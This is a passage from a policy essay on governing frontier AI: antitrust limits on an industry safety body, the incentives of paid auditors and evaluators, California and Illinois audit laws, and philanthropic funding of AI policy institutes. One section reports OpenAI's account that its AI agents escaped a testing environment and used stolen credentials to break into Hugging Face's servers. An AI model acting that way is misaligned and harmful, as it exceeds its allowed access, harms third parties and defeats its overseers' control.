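The subscribers have to show an agreement, and similar public statements by four executives don't necessarily amount to one. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that point to an actual agreement, not just parallel behaviour. The private talks about a standards body may make the claim look stronger, but talks about common tests don't prove that the companies agreed to slow down. The subscribers also have to link the alleged agreement to harm they suffered as customers.

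The companies have disagreed about how much legal protection they need. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. An exemption without supervision would give SAFA one of FINRA's privileges without the oversight that justifies it.

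Aidan Gomez's charge that the large laboratories are forming a "cartel" is broader than the lawsuit, because rules can favour incumbents without breaking the law. If testing cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on testing, while one with $100 million would spend 5 per cent. Hassabis replies that his plan exempts models below the frontier, lets any organisation with a capable enough model qualify, and gives open-source developers a place on the board.

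This answers the charge for most start-ups and universities, but not for a company like Cohere if it approaches the frontier, because its larger rivals would be helping to set the threshold and the tests. But strict rules wouldn't always serve the founders' interests. If SAFA delayed a Google model while Meta remained outside, Meta would gain. A threshold low enough to include Meta would protect the public better and cost the founders less business, but it would look more like an attempt to burden rivals.

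SAFA could reduce the suspicion by publishing how it sets the threshold, letting non-members challenge it before independent arbitrators, and preventing members from seeing one another's prices and launch plans. Companies can also describe a planned joint venture to the Justice Department and ask whether officials intend to challenge it. The department publishes its answer, so outsiders would learn more about SAFA's design. A favourable answer wouldn't stop subscribers or rival developers from suing.

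## Private auditors paid by the companies they examine

Each signatory of the White House accord has until 31 December 2026 to hire an outside auditor, and SAFA's planners want to set qualifications for auditors. Auditors check whether a company follows a set of rules, while evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves. Both usually depend on the company they examine for fees, access or both.

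### Two ways to buy scrutiny

In the simpler design, a company picks its own assessor, agrees the scope, pays for the audit and receives the report. Developers have practical reasons to do this, such as outsiders' expertise and the extra capacity they supply during intensive testing (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). The public, however, wants an audit to reveal what the company would rather keep quiet, and a company that controls the scope can easily prevent that.

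The accord doesn't define who may assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, says an auditor could therefore review controls it had helped to design, or agree to a scope that left out the major risks. Customers could then mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a second design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Companies still choose and pay, but from a list that the government controls:

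1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses several private regulators, and each develops its own way of achieving that outcome.
3. The law requires every developer to buy the services of one of these regulators. Developers may choose among them.
4. The government measures the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

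Hadfield and Clark want private firms to compete to invent better methods of oversight, because governments struggle to hire the necessary experts and keep up with the technology. Their plan also has a better claim to legitimacy than an audit that a company buys for itself, because elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable and the government can take back the power it delegates to the private regulators.

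The plan depends on its fourth step, in which officials judge the regulators. A government can count road accidents and see which regulator's clients have too many. AI disasters should be too rare for that, a problem a FINRA for AI would share, so officials would have to judge regulators by something else, such as scores on a test of biological knowledge. Whoever designed the test would then make much of the choice that the plan reserves for elected officials.

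### The bills for verification organisations

American bills have taken up parts of this idea under the name "independent verification organisation". Under the first version of the best known, California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut.

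Either version would have let a private body weaken the legal position of people who had never dealt with it. A cyclist run over by a certified delivery robot, for example, would have started her case at a disadvantage because a firm she had never heard of had approved the robot's software.

California's SB 813 stalled in 2025, and its backer, the non-profit Fathom, planned to try again there and in other states, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). By June 2026 the bill proposed a seven-member state commission to write the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped the commission too.

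Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating verification organisations, and applicants propose their own metrics and methods. An organisation may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. It can lose its designation over conflicts of interest. Developers don't have to hire a verification organisation, and in a lawsuit over harm an audit is relevant but not conclusive.

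A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from doing audits that state law relies on. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they would add state rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)).

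California has therefore adopted Hadfield and Clark's licences without their required outcomes or their requirement that companies buy regulatory services. Illinois has done nearly the reverse with SB 315, which requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must describe any material departures from the law and disclose conflicts of interest. The attorney general can see the report, and the developer publishes a summary. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but business groups had told California's legislators that AI auditing had hardly any standards.

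Other governments are further behind. Virginia ordered a study of whether to license verification organisations, with a report due by 1 November 2026 (Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*). The Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). The New York State Assembly (2026) received a bill on third-party verification in July and sent it to committee.

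Of the proposals in Congress, the Great American AI Act, the draft that became FRONTIER, went furthest towards making AI auditing a licensed profession. A federal centre would have licensed verification organisations, received their findings and referred problems to the attorney general. Large developers would have had to hire one of these organisations twice a year. OpenAI backs FRONTIER, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

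| | California | Illinois | Hadfield and Clark's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises the assessor? | A state agency, by designation | State law requires the audit, and the developer picks the auditor | The government, by licence |
| Who pays? | The assessed company | The developer | The developer |
| Who decides? | The assessor, using its own methods | The auditor, on whether the developer complied | The government on outcomes, the private regulator on methods |
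| What is public? | The agency's criteria | A summary of the findings | Depends on the licence |
| Who can correct it? | The agency, by ending the designation | The attorney general, who can read the full report | The government, by withdrawing the licence |
| What makes it bind? | Nothing, since audits are voluntary | State law | Law |

### When honesty costs more than it earns

In all three designs the company can take its business elsewhere. Suppose an auditor finds something seriously wrong. A false report pleases the client but may come to light later. If money were the auditor's only motive, it would stay honest when

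p × L > F

where *p* is the chance that a false report comes to light, *L* is what the auditor would then lose, and *F* is the income it would lose by reporting honestly.

A hypothetical auditor has four clients, each expected to pay it $2 million a year for five years, or $10 million in total. If it reports a problem at one client, that client will leave, so honesty costs the auditor $10 million (F). If it hides the problem and is found out, all four clients will leave, and it will lose $40 million (L). With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the expected loss from lying is $2 million, a fifth of the cost of honesty. Honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above 25 per cent.

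If a public agency repeated a fifth of all audits and caught nine in ten of the false reports among them, the chance of exposure would rise to about 22 per cent, which still isn't quite enough.

| Arrangement | Cost of honesty (F) | Chance of exposure (p) | Expected loss from lying (p × L) | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | $10m | 5% | $2m | No |
| Client chooses, a common pool pays | $10m | 5% | $2m | No |
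| Client chooses and pays, with repeat audits | $10m | 22% | $8.8m | No |
| Random assignment, pool pays | $0 | 5% | $2m | Yes |
| The same, but the client can offer a job worth $3m | $3m | 5% | $2m | No |
| The same job offer, with repeat audits | $3m | 22% | $8.8m | Yes |

Pooled payment achieves little if the company still chooses its auditor, because the auditor's pay depends on being chosen. Random assignment makes the biggest difference, since it prevents the company from punishing an auditor by switching to another. The company can still reward the auditor in other ways, but repeat audits deal with those rewards.

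Most auditors have a conscience and professional pride, so the inequality describes the pressure on them and doesn't predict what they will do. It can also hold for a firm but not for the person who signs. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, as evidence that auditors have a reputation to protect. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1 per cent of the firm's revenue of about $9 billion. Andersen as a whole had good reason to risk losing Enron, but the Houston partners whose careers depended on that one client had much less reason to do so. In 2002 Congress required the lead partner on a public company's audit to change every five years.

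### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but around 1970 they began to charge the companies and governments that issue bonds. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's followed for corporate bonds in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while it was the only one charging issuers. Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match after it started charging too, and they rose more for bonds that brought in higher fees.

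Competition among auditors doesn't necessarily make them more reliable. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied what happened as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share. The two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Regulatory markets, in which developers would choose among competing regulators, could have the same problem. Hadfield and Clark can reply that nobody was withdrawing the licences of rating agencies that performed badly, whereas under their proposal the government would, provided it could detect the bad performance.

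The rating agencies' worst failure was on mortgage securities. The US commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 per cent of those Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Fees weren't the only cause, because the agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. The penalties also came late. Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle government lawsuits in 2015, when many of the people who had issued the ratings could have long since moved on.

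In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind, so that issuers could no longer shop around for ratings. The final law only told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it.

### Random assignment in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested this kind of reform on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the factory chose and paid. The audits recorded 7 per cent of the factories as exceeding the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke, but independent measurements arranged by the researchers showed that 59 per cent did.

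The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories. They left about half under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned the auditors at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same flat fee.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories to repeat the measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

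Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied with a pollution standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported much more honestly under the new one, so the reform didn't simply attract more honest firms. Emissions from factories under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, so owners had reason to fear a truthful report. In 2015 Gujarat made random assignment part of its rules.

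The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The inequality suggests that the changes reinforce each other. Random assignment and central payment gave auditors less to lose by reporting honestly, and back-checks made them more likely to be caught if they didn't.

AI auditors would probably change their behaviour in the same way, since those that need repeat business are in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat. Back-checking may even be easier for AI. A developer can preserve the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested so that a second team can run the same tests on it, whereas a factory's emissions change from hour to hour.

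Other features of the Gujarat experiment would be hard to reproduce in AI. The engineers knew how to measure particulates, and the law set a limit in milligrams, whereas AI evaluators often disagree about what a test score means. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, but there are about five frontier developers, and perhaps two or three evaluators able to test for a given danger. With so few evaluators, random assignment would soon send the same one back to the same company. An accurate report would also do less good where no regulator can act on it.

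Parts of the reform already have supporters. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies currently choose their own. Anthropic published a framework in June 2026 that suggests government money or pooled funding for the same purpose. If developers paid into a pool but continued to choose their evaluators, the evaluators would still be under pressure to please them.

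### Who examines frontier models now

Donors, developers and taxpayers each pay for some of the testing of AI systems. METR, a non-profit in California, studies whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own. It relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. METR says it hasn't taken payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Irregular, a venture-backed security company, sells its testing to developers. The British government funds the AI Security Institute, which tests models that developers share voluntarily.

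These evaluators have different funders, but developers control all access to unreleased models. METR could survive without company money and still lose most of its subject matter if companies stopped inviting it. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, seems less vulnerable to losing access. In a discussion under *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, one of its members wrote that it didn't depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be a pity but wouldn't threaten its existence. Such a group can speak more freely but may have less inside information.

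Companies differ in how much control they have over what their auditors publish. METR disclosed in August 2025 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of its report on GPT-5 because the company had shared sensitive information, but said this wasn't true of its other reports. Readers can't know what a company would have struck out, so even a harmless review makes a report less convincing. Under Anthropic's June framework, an evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and publish its own review, including any disagreement with the company's main conclusions. It would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish.

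In September 2026 several chief executives called for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed giving them "employee-like access" so they could verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. Over a hundred researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations replied in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that no AI company own, govern or do other significant business with an embedded evaluator, that no reward depend on its findings, and that it keep full editorial control. They also asked each company to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.

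Some critics doubt that such conditions are enough. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) directs most of his objections at the Forum's longer independence standard, AEF-1. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who used to work at the developer he is assessing, relies on funding from the charity of one of its investors, and receives a generous job offer during the evaluation from his sister, who works there.

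Bak-Coleman considers the evaluations clearly captured, but the gaps he lists show only that someone could have influenced a report. Most of these gaps would be easy to close. Evaluators could declare job offers, wait a year before joining a company they had assessed, and publish their donors' holdings. He is right that AEF-1 can't deal with a company's power to withhold future access. No disclosure rule could, because that would take a law or a long contract guaranteeing access.

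### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on the employees who answer their questions. In July 2026 OpenAI said that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

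On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported both sides.

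Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't published the messages or explained which rule they broke. A company can have good reasons to discipline someone who shares secrets an evaluator doesn't need. Balesni and his colleagues maintain in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Whoever is right, engineers who saw three colleagues lose their jobs, and heard that contact with an evaluator was the reason, have an incentive to tell the next evaluator less. The three researchers wrote that they feared this effect.

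Random assignment and pooled payment wouldn't solve this problem, since the pressure falls on the employee, not the evaluator. The contract between a developer and its evaluator could list the subjects staff may discuss and name an outside arbitrator for disputes. This would protect employees who kept to the list and help the company discipline those who didn't.

### What assessment needs around it

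The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that campaigns for digital rights, supports outside assessment but worries that legislators will design it badly. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poor system could miss the most serious ways AI causes harm, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of hiring software. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit report.

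An honest auditor with a poor test would still mislead the public. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise, but notes that it is hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know, and to predict how people will use or misuse a system.

The Center has drawn up eight conditions for effective assessment. Miranda Bogen, who directs its AI Governance Lab and helped to write them, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". In that interview she named four such tools:

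- **Measurement standards**, so that assessors don't each invent their own idea of a pass.
- **Channels for bad news**, through which people outside the company learn of a failed safety check.
- **A duty to fix** the problems that an assessment finds.
- **A clear allocation of responsibilities**, which stops the exercise from becoming a formality.

Illinois partly provides the second, because its attorney general can read the audit reports. California's law may eventually help with the first, through the working groups that advise its agency on standards. The accord provides less, because auditors report to the company's own board. An auditor could do everything right without anyone outside the company learning that the model had failed.

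## Philanthropic funders and the institutes they support

Fathom, a non-profit with no power over any AI developer, brought the proposal to license private verification organisations to California's legislature. Non-profits like Fathom supply many of the ideas, drafts and specialists behind AI rules, and a few rich donors pay for much of this work.

### From a gift to a rule

A gift can shape the law without anyone giving an order. It usually takes seven steps:

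1. A donor decides that a problem deserves money.
2. A foundation's staff turn that interest into grants.
3. An institute uses a grant to hire researchers.
4. The institute's leaders choose a research agenda, which settles what the researchers study and what they leave alone.
5. Some of the people the institute trains go to work in government.
6. Officials who need a text quickly ask experts they already know for a draft.
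7. A president, agency or legislature adopts the text.

Suppose a hundred people want jobs in AI policy. Fifty worry mainly about catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, and fifty about discrimination and lost jobs. One donor pays institutes to hire 20 people from the first group, and another pays for 2 from the second. An official who seeks advice will find that 20 of the 22 available experts talk about catastrophes, even though all of them are sincere and nobody has told them what to think.

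### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to hand over the results of their safety tests. The research organisation RAND did some of the drafting.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provided most of the money for RAND's AI research. Its funding followed Jason Matheny from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which he founded, to RAND, which he went on to run after working in the White House. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

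| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | Matheny joins the Biden White House and brings in Ben Buchanan from CSET |
| July 2022 | Matheny becomes RAND's chief executive |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy gives RAND about $5.5 million |
| 19 September 2023 | RAND's Jeff Alstott gives a Senate subcommittee six policy recommendations |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy gives RAND another $10.5 million, and Biden signs the order |
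| July 2024 | Open Philanthropy gives RAND $2.5 million more |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order |

*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, a record kept by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, describes the October gift as money for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He divided it between a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for the study of China and a research fund for policymakers. Open Philanthropy was backing Matheny more than a particular project, and explained the 2024 gift partly by how impressed it was with his earlier work, including in the White House.

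The two gifts of 2023 totalled $16 million, less than 5 per cent of RAND's annual revenue, which ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* put at over $350 million. RAND as a whole could have done without the money, but its much smaller AI group probably couldn't have grown so fast.

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4 of the order. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised this in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that Matheny had admitted RAND's part in the drafting a few days before Biden signed the order, and that it contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. A RAND spokesperson said its staff had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions, and that Matheny had no role in writing the order.

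The House science committee was worried too, and in December 2023 it wrote to NIST, the standards agency that the order had told to work out how to test AI models, about the influence that research from groups like RAND might have there (DailyAI, *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body*, 2023).

### What the record leaves unproven

Nobody seriously disputes that Open Philanthropy paid RAND and that RAND contributed to the order. Cruz argued that RAND's connections explained its work, because the order benefited established AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

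The dates only partly support him. Open Philanthropy made its larger gift in the month Biden signed, too late to have paid for much of the drafting, but the April gift came early enough. The six recommendations are weak evidence of hidden influence, because Alstott had made them in open session six weeks earlier and any official could have borrowed them.

Cruz also got some connections wrong. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but neither company controlled or funded it. He described Matheny as a member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, but Matheny had left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

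The connection through Moskovitz is better documented. He invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in early 2021 and moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity only in 2025. So when Biden signed the order, a major donor to RAND's AI work personally owned part of a company that had to obey it. This was a conflict of interest, but it is harder to say what Moskovitz stood to gain, because Anthropic had to file the same reports as its rivals. The duty might still have helped Anthropic if the paperwork put off smaller competitors, though any company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations can also afford to file the reports.

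In the White House, Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. He told the Washington Examiner that he followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Georgetown kept paying his salary while he was there, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so the donors weren't paying him. The newspaper, generally critical of these arrangements, acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

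Donors to RAND and CSET decided which experts would have jobs, time and colleagues when the White House needed help, though no public evidence shows that a donor told anyone at either institute what to write. It is hard to know how much difference this made, because White House officials had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023 and would probably have asked for something similar without RAND.

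### The Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists in AI and biotechnology, then pays them for one or two years while they work in executive agencies, congressional offices or think tanks. Its programme for 2027 still works this way, according to a notice from Rutgers University. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Defense Department, key Senate offices and RAND had taken fellows, and that Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder.

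According to Fortune's (2023) summary of Politico's reporting that October, more than a dozen Horizon fellows were working on AI in Washington, and critics feared that they would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would immediately restrict technology companies. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the placements a conflict of interest. Horizon answered that it doesn't pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

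In a reply carried by The New American, a conservative magazine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that the funder had any say in choosing, training or placing Horizon's fellows. He also said that Horizon's founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they had a legal entity. Both statements can be true, because Open Philanthropy could influence the fellowship without picking the fellows. It had already paid for the programme's design and could decide whether to fund it again.

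Horizon's grants also show how hard it can be to identify an institute's funders. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39 per cent. The next two sources, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, together gave $14 million. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let individuals direct gifts without naming themselves in public. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to the directory fundsforNGOs, but that rule doesn't exclude gifts from a person who got rich from an AI company.

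### How much money there is, and who earned it where

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). That total includes global health and animal welfare, so it does not measure AI funding. Coefficient Giving also reported that more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as the year before. Mizell (2026) reported in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI.

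| Funder | Size | Source of the money | Known ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2025, for all causes | Mostly Facebook shares | Moskovitz's Anthropic stake, now in his charity |
| Future of Life Institute | A cryptocurrency gift worth about $665 million on paper in 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum | Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic |
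| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years, pledged in October 2025 | Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar | Mozilla, a member, depends heavily on payments from Google |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26 per cent of OpenAI | OpenAI's rise in value | The whole fortune |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares | Anthropic's rise in value | The whole fortune |

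The Future of Life Institute campaigns and makes grants. In March 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI. Humanity AI's members are interested in different questions, including how AI affects work, schools, culture and democracy.

The two largest pools of money come from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, began with small grants, announcing $40.5 million for 208 community groups and charities in December 2025. It has promised at least $25 billion over time for health research and for what it calls AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the resilience work, so he helps decide which outside safety researchers the foundation funds.

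Anthropic announced its fund in October 2026. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company will wholly own it and won't use its shares for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, though the pledges aren't legally binding. The company went public on 19 November at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At that value, 5 per cent of it is worth about $75 billion. If the fund spent a twentieth of that each year, it would give away nearly four times as much as Coefficient did in 2025.

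Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that he expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American giving. His forecast assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies now rises and falls with the value of those companies. If a strict safety law cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, its fund would lose $7.5 billion, and the researchers who had argued for the law might have reduced their own funding.

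### Reich and Saunders-Hastings on the power of donors

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that a large foundation is a strange thing for a democracy to encourage. A company that serves people badly loses customers, and a politician who does so loses votes, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters. It can follow its founder's wishes long after the founder's death. The public also shares the cost, because donors pay less tax. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026), in *Gilded Giving 2026*, put this tax subsidy at up to 73 cents of every dollar the richest Americans give.

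Reich still finds two reasons to allow foundations, pluralism and discovery. If many donors support different ideas of the public good, officials don't decide alone which ideas survive. He thinks this argument is limited, since rich people's preferences count for more. He puts more weight on discovery. Politicians look to the next election and companies to their next results, but a foundation can pay for an experiment that may take twenty years. If it works, voters and their representatives can decide whether to adopt it.

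AI safety philanthropy does quite well on the discovery test. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority years before ChatGPT's release in 2022, while most politicians were still ignoring the subject. By the time governments wanted advice on dangerous models, some researchers had already studied them. Britain and the United States then set up public institutes to do some of the testing themselves, much as Reich would hope.

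But Reich's argument also depends on the public judging the results. That happened in California, where elected legislators debated and passed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order, a figure that Cruz's letter doesn't trace to RAND. It happened much less with the order itself. An executive order needs no vote or public comment, so few people could have known that a grant-funded institute was helping to write it.

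There is less pluralism among funders. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz had meant Coefficient's research and grant recommendations for any donor to use. This is generous and helps donors avoid bad grants, but it also means that additional donors don't necessarily bring independent opinions. Many of the specialists come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, in a 2024 survey of the movement's members, 70 per cent leaned left, 75 per cent were white and the average age was 32. Humanity AI widens the range of concerns, but its $100 million a year is small compared with the fortunes coming from AI companies. Philanthropy does sometimes fund its own critics, since the Institute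 for Policy Studies, which published *Gilded Giving 2026*, receives grants from a foundation.

In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that donors can usurp decisions that citizens should make together as equals, and can treat the people they help as incapable of judging what is good for them. In 2010, for example, Mark Zuckerberg promised $100 million to overhaul the schools of Newark, New Jersey, and many residents first heard about it from Oprah Winfrey's television show. By her argument, residents would have had reason to object even if every school had improved.

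Paying for research is far from governing, because legislators can ignore a report. Horizon's fellowships, which place specialists in congressional offices, come closer. A member of the House of Representatives may employ only 18 permanent staff, so a free specialist is a substantial gift, and the donors have chosen the specialism. An office that needs help with care homes as much as with AI may get it only for AI. But the member picks the fellow, sets the work and can end the placement. The member also answers to voters for any bill the fellow drafts, so the decision remains with someone they elected.

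Congress helped create the need for donor-funded experts when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The office cost about $20 million a year, and Horizon took in roughly half that much a year from 2022 to 2024. If Congress employed its own experts, which it could afford to do, donors would have much less of its work to pay for.

### When officials adopt an institute's text

An institute's answers to the six questions change when officials copy its draft into a rule.

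| | Institute that only advises | Institute whose text officials adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | Nobody, and it needs no mandate | Nobody, though the official who signs has one |
| Who pays? | Donors, usually for a few years at a time | The same donors, whom people subject to the rule may never hear of |
| Who decides? | The institute on its conclusions, the donor on the next grant | The official, if there is time and expertise to change the draft |
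| What is published? | Reports, and often the names of funders | The final rule, but not necessarily the draft or who wrote it |
| Who can overturn it? | Readers can simply disagree | A later government, the legislature or the courts |
| What makes it bind? | Nothing | Law |

Biden's order did well on the fifth question because Trump could revoke it with a signature, which no president could do to a contract among AI companies. The public also had a chance to object to part of the order when the Commerce Department invited comments in September 2024 on a proposed rule to carry out the reporting duty.

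Outsiders couldn't tell whether White House lawyers had rewritten RAND's drafts completely or hardly touched them. Officials could easily fix this by publishing any text they receive from outside alongside the final rule, and naming the writer's employer and main funders. The same requirement should apply to companies, which also send officials draft clauses. A minister or president who had to disclose a donor-funded draft would have a reason to seek a second opinion before signing.

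### Would industry be the only voice?

The main defence of this money is that AI companies would otherwise have little competition in shaping AI policy. They employ most of the people who understand the best models, and they can reach politicians directly. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks played a key role in persuading Trump not to sign an AI order in May 2026. AI companies and their leaders also gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms (Campaign Legal Center, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, 2026), six times what Horizon received in three years.

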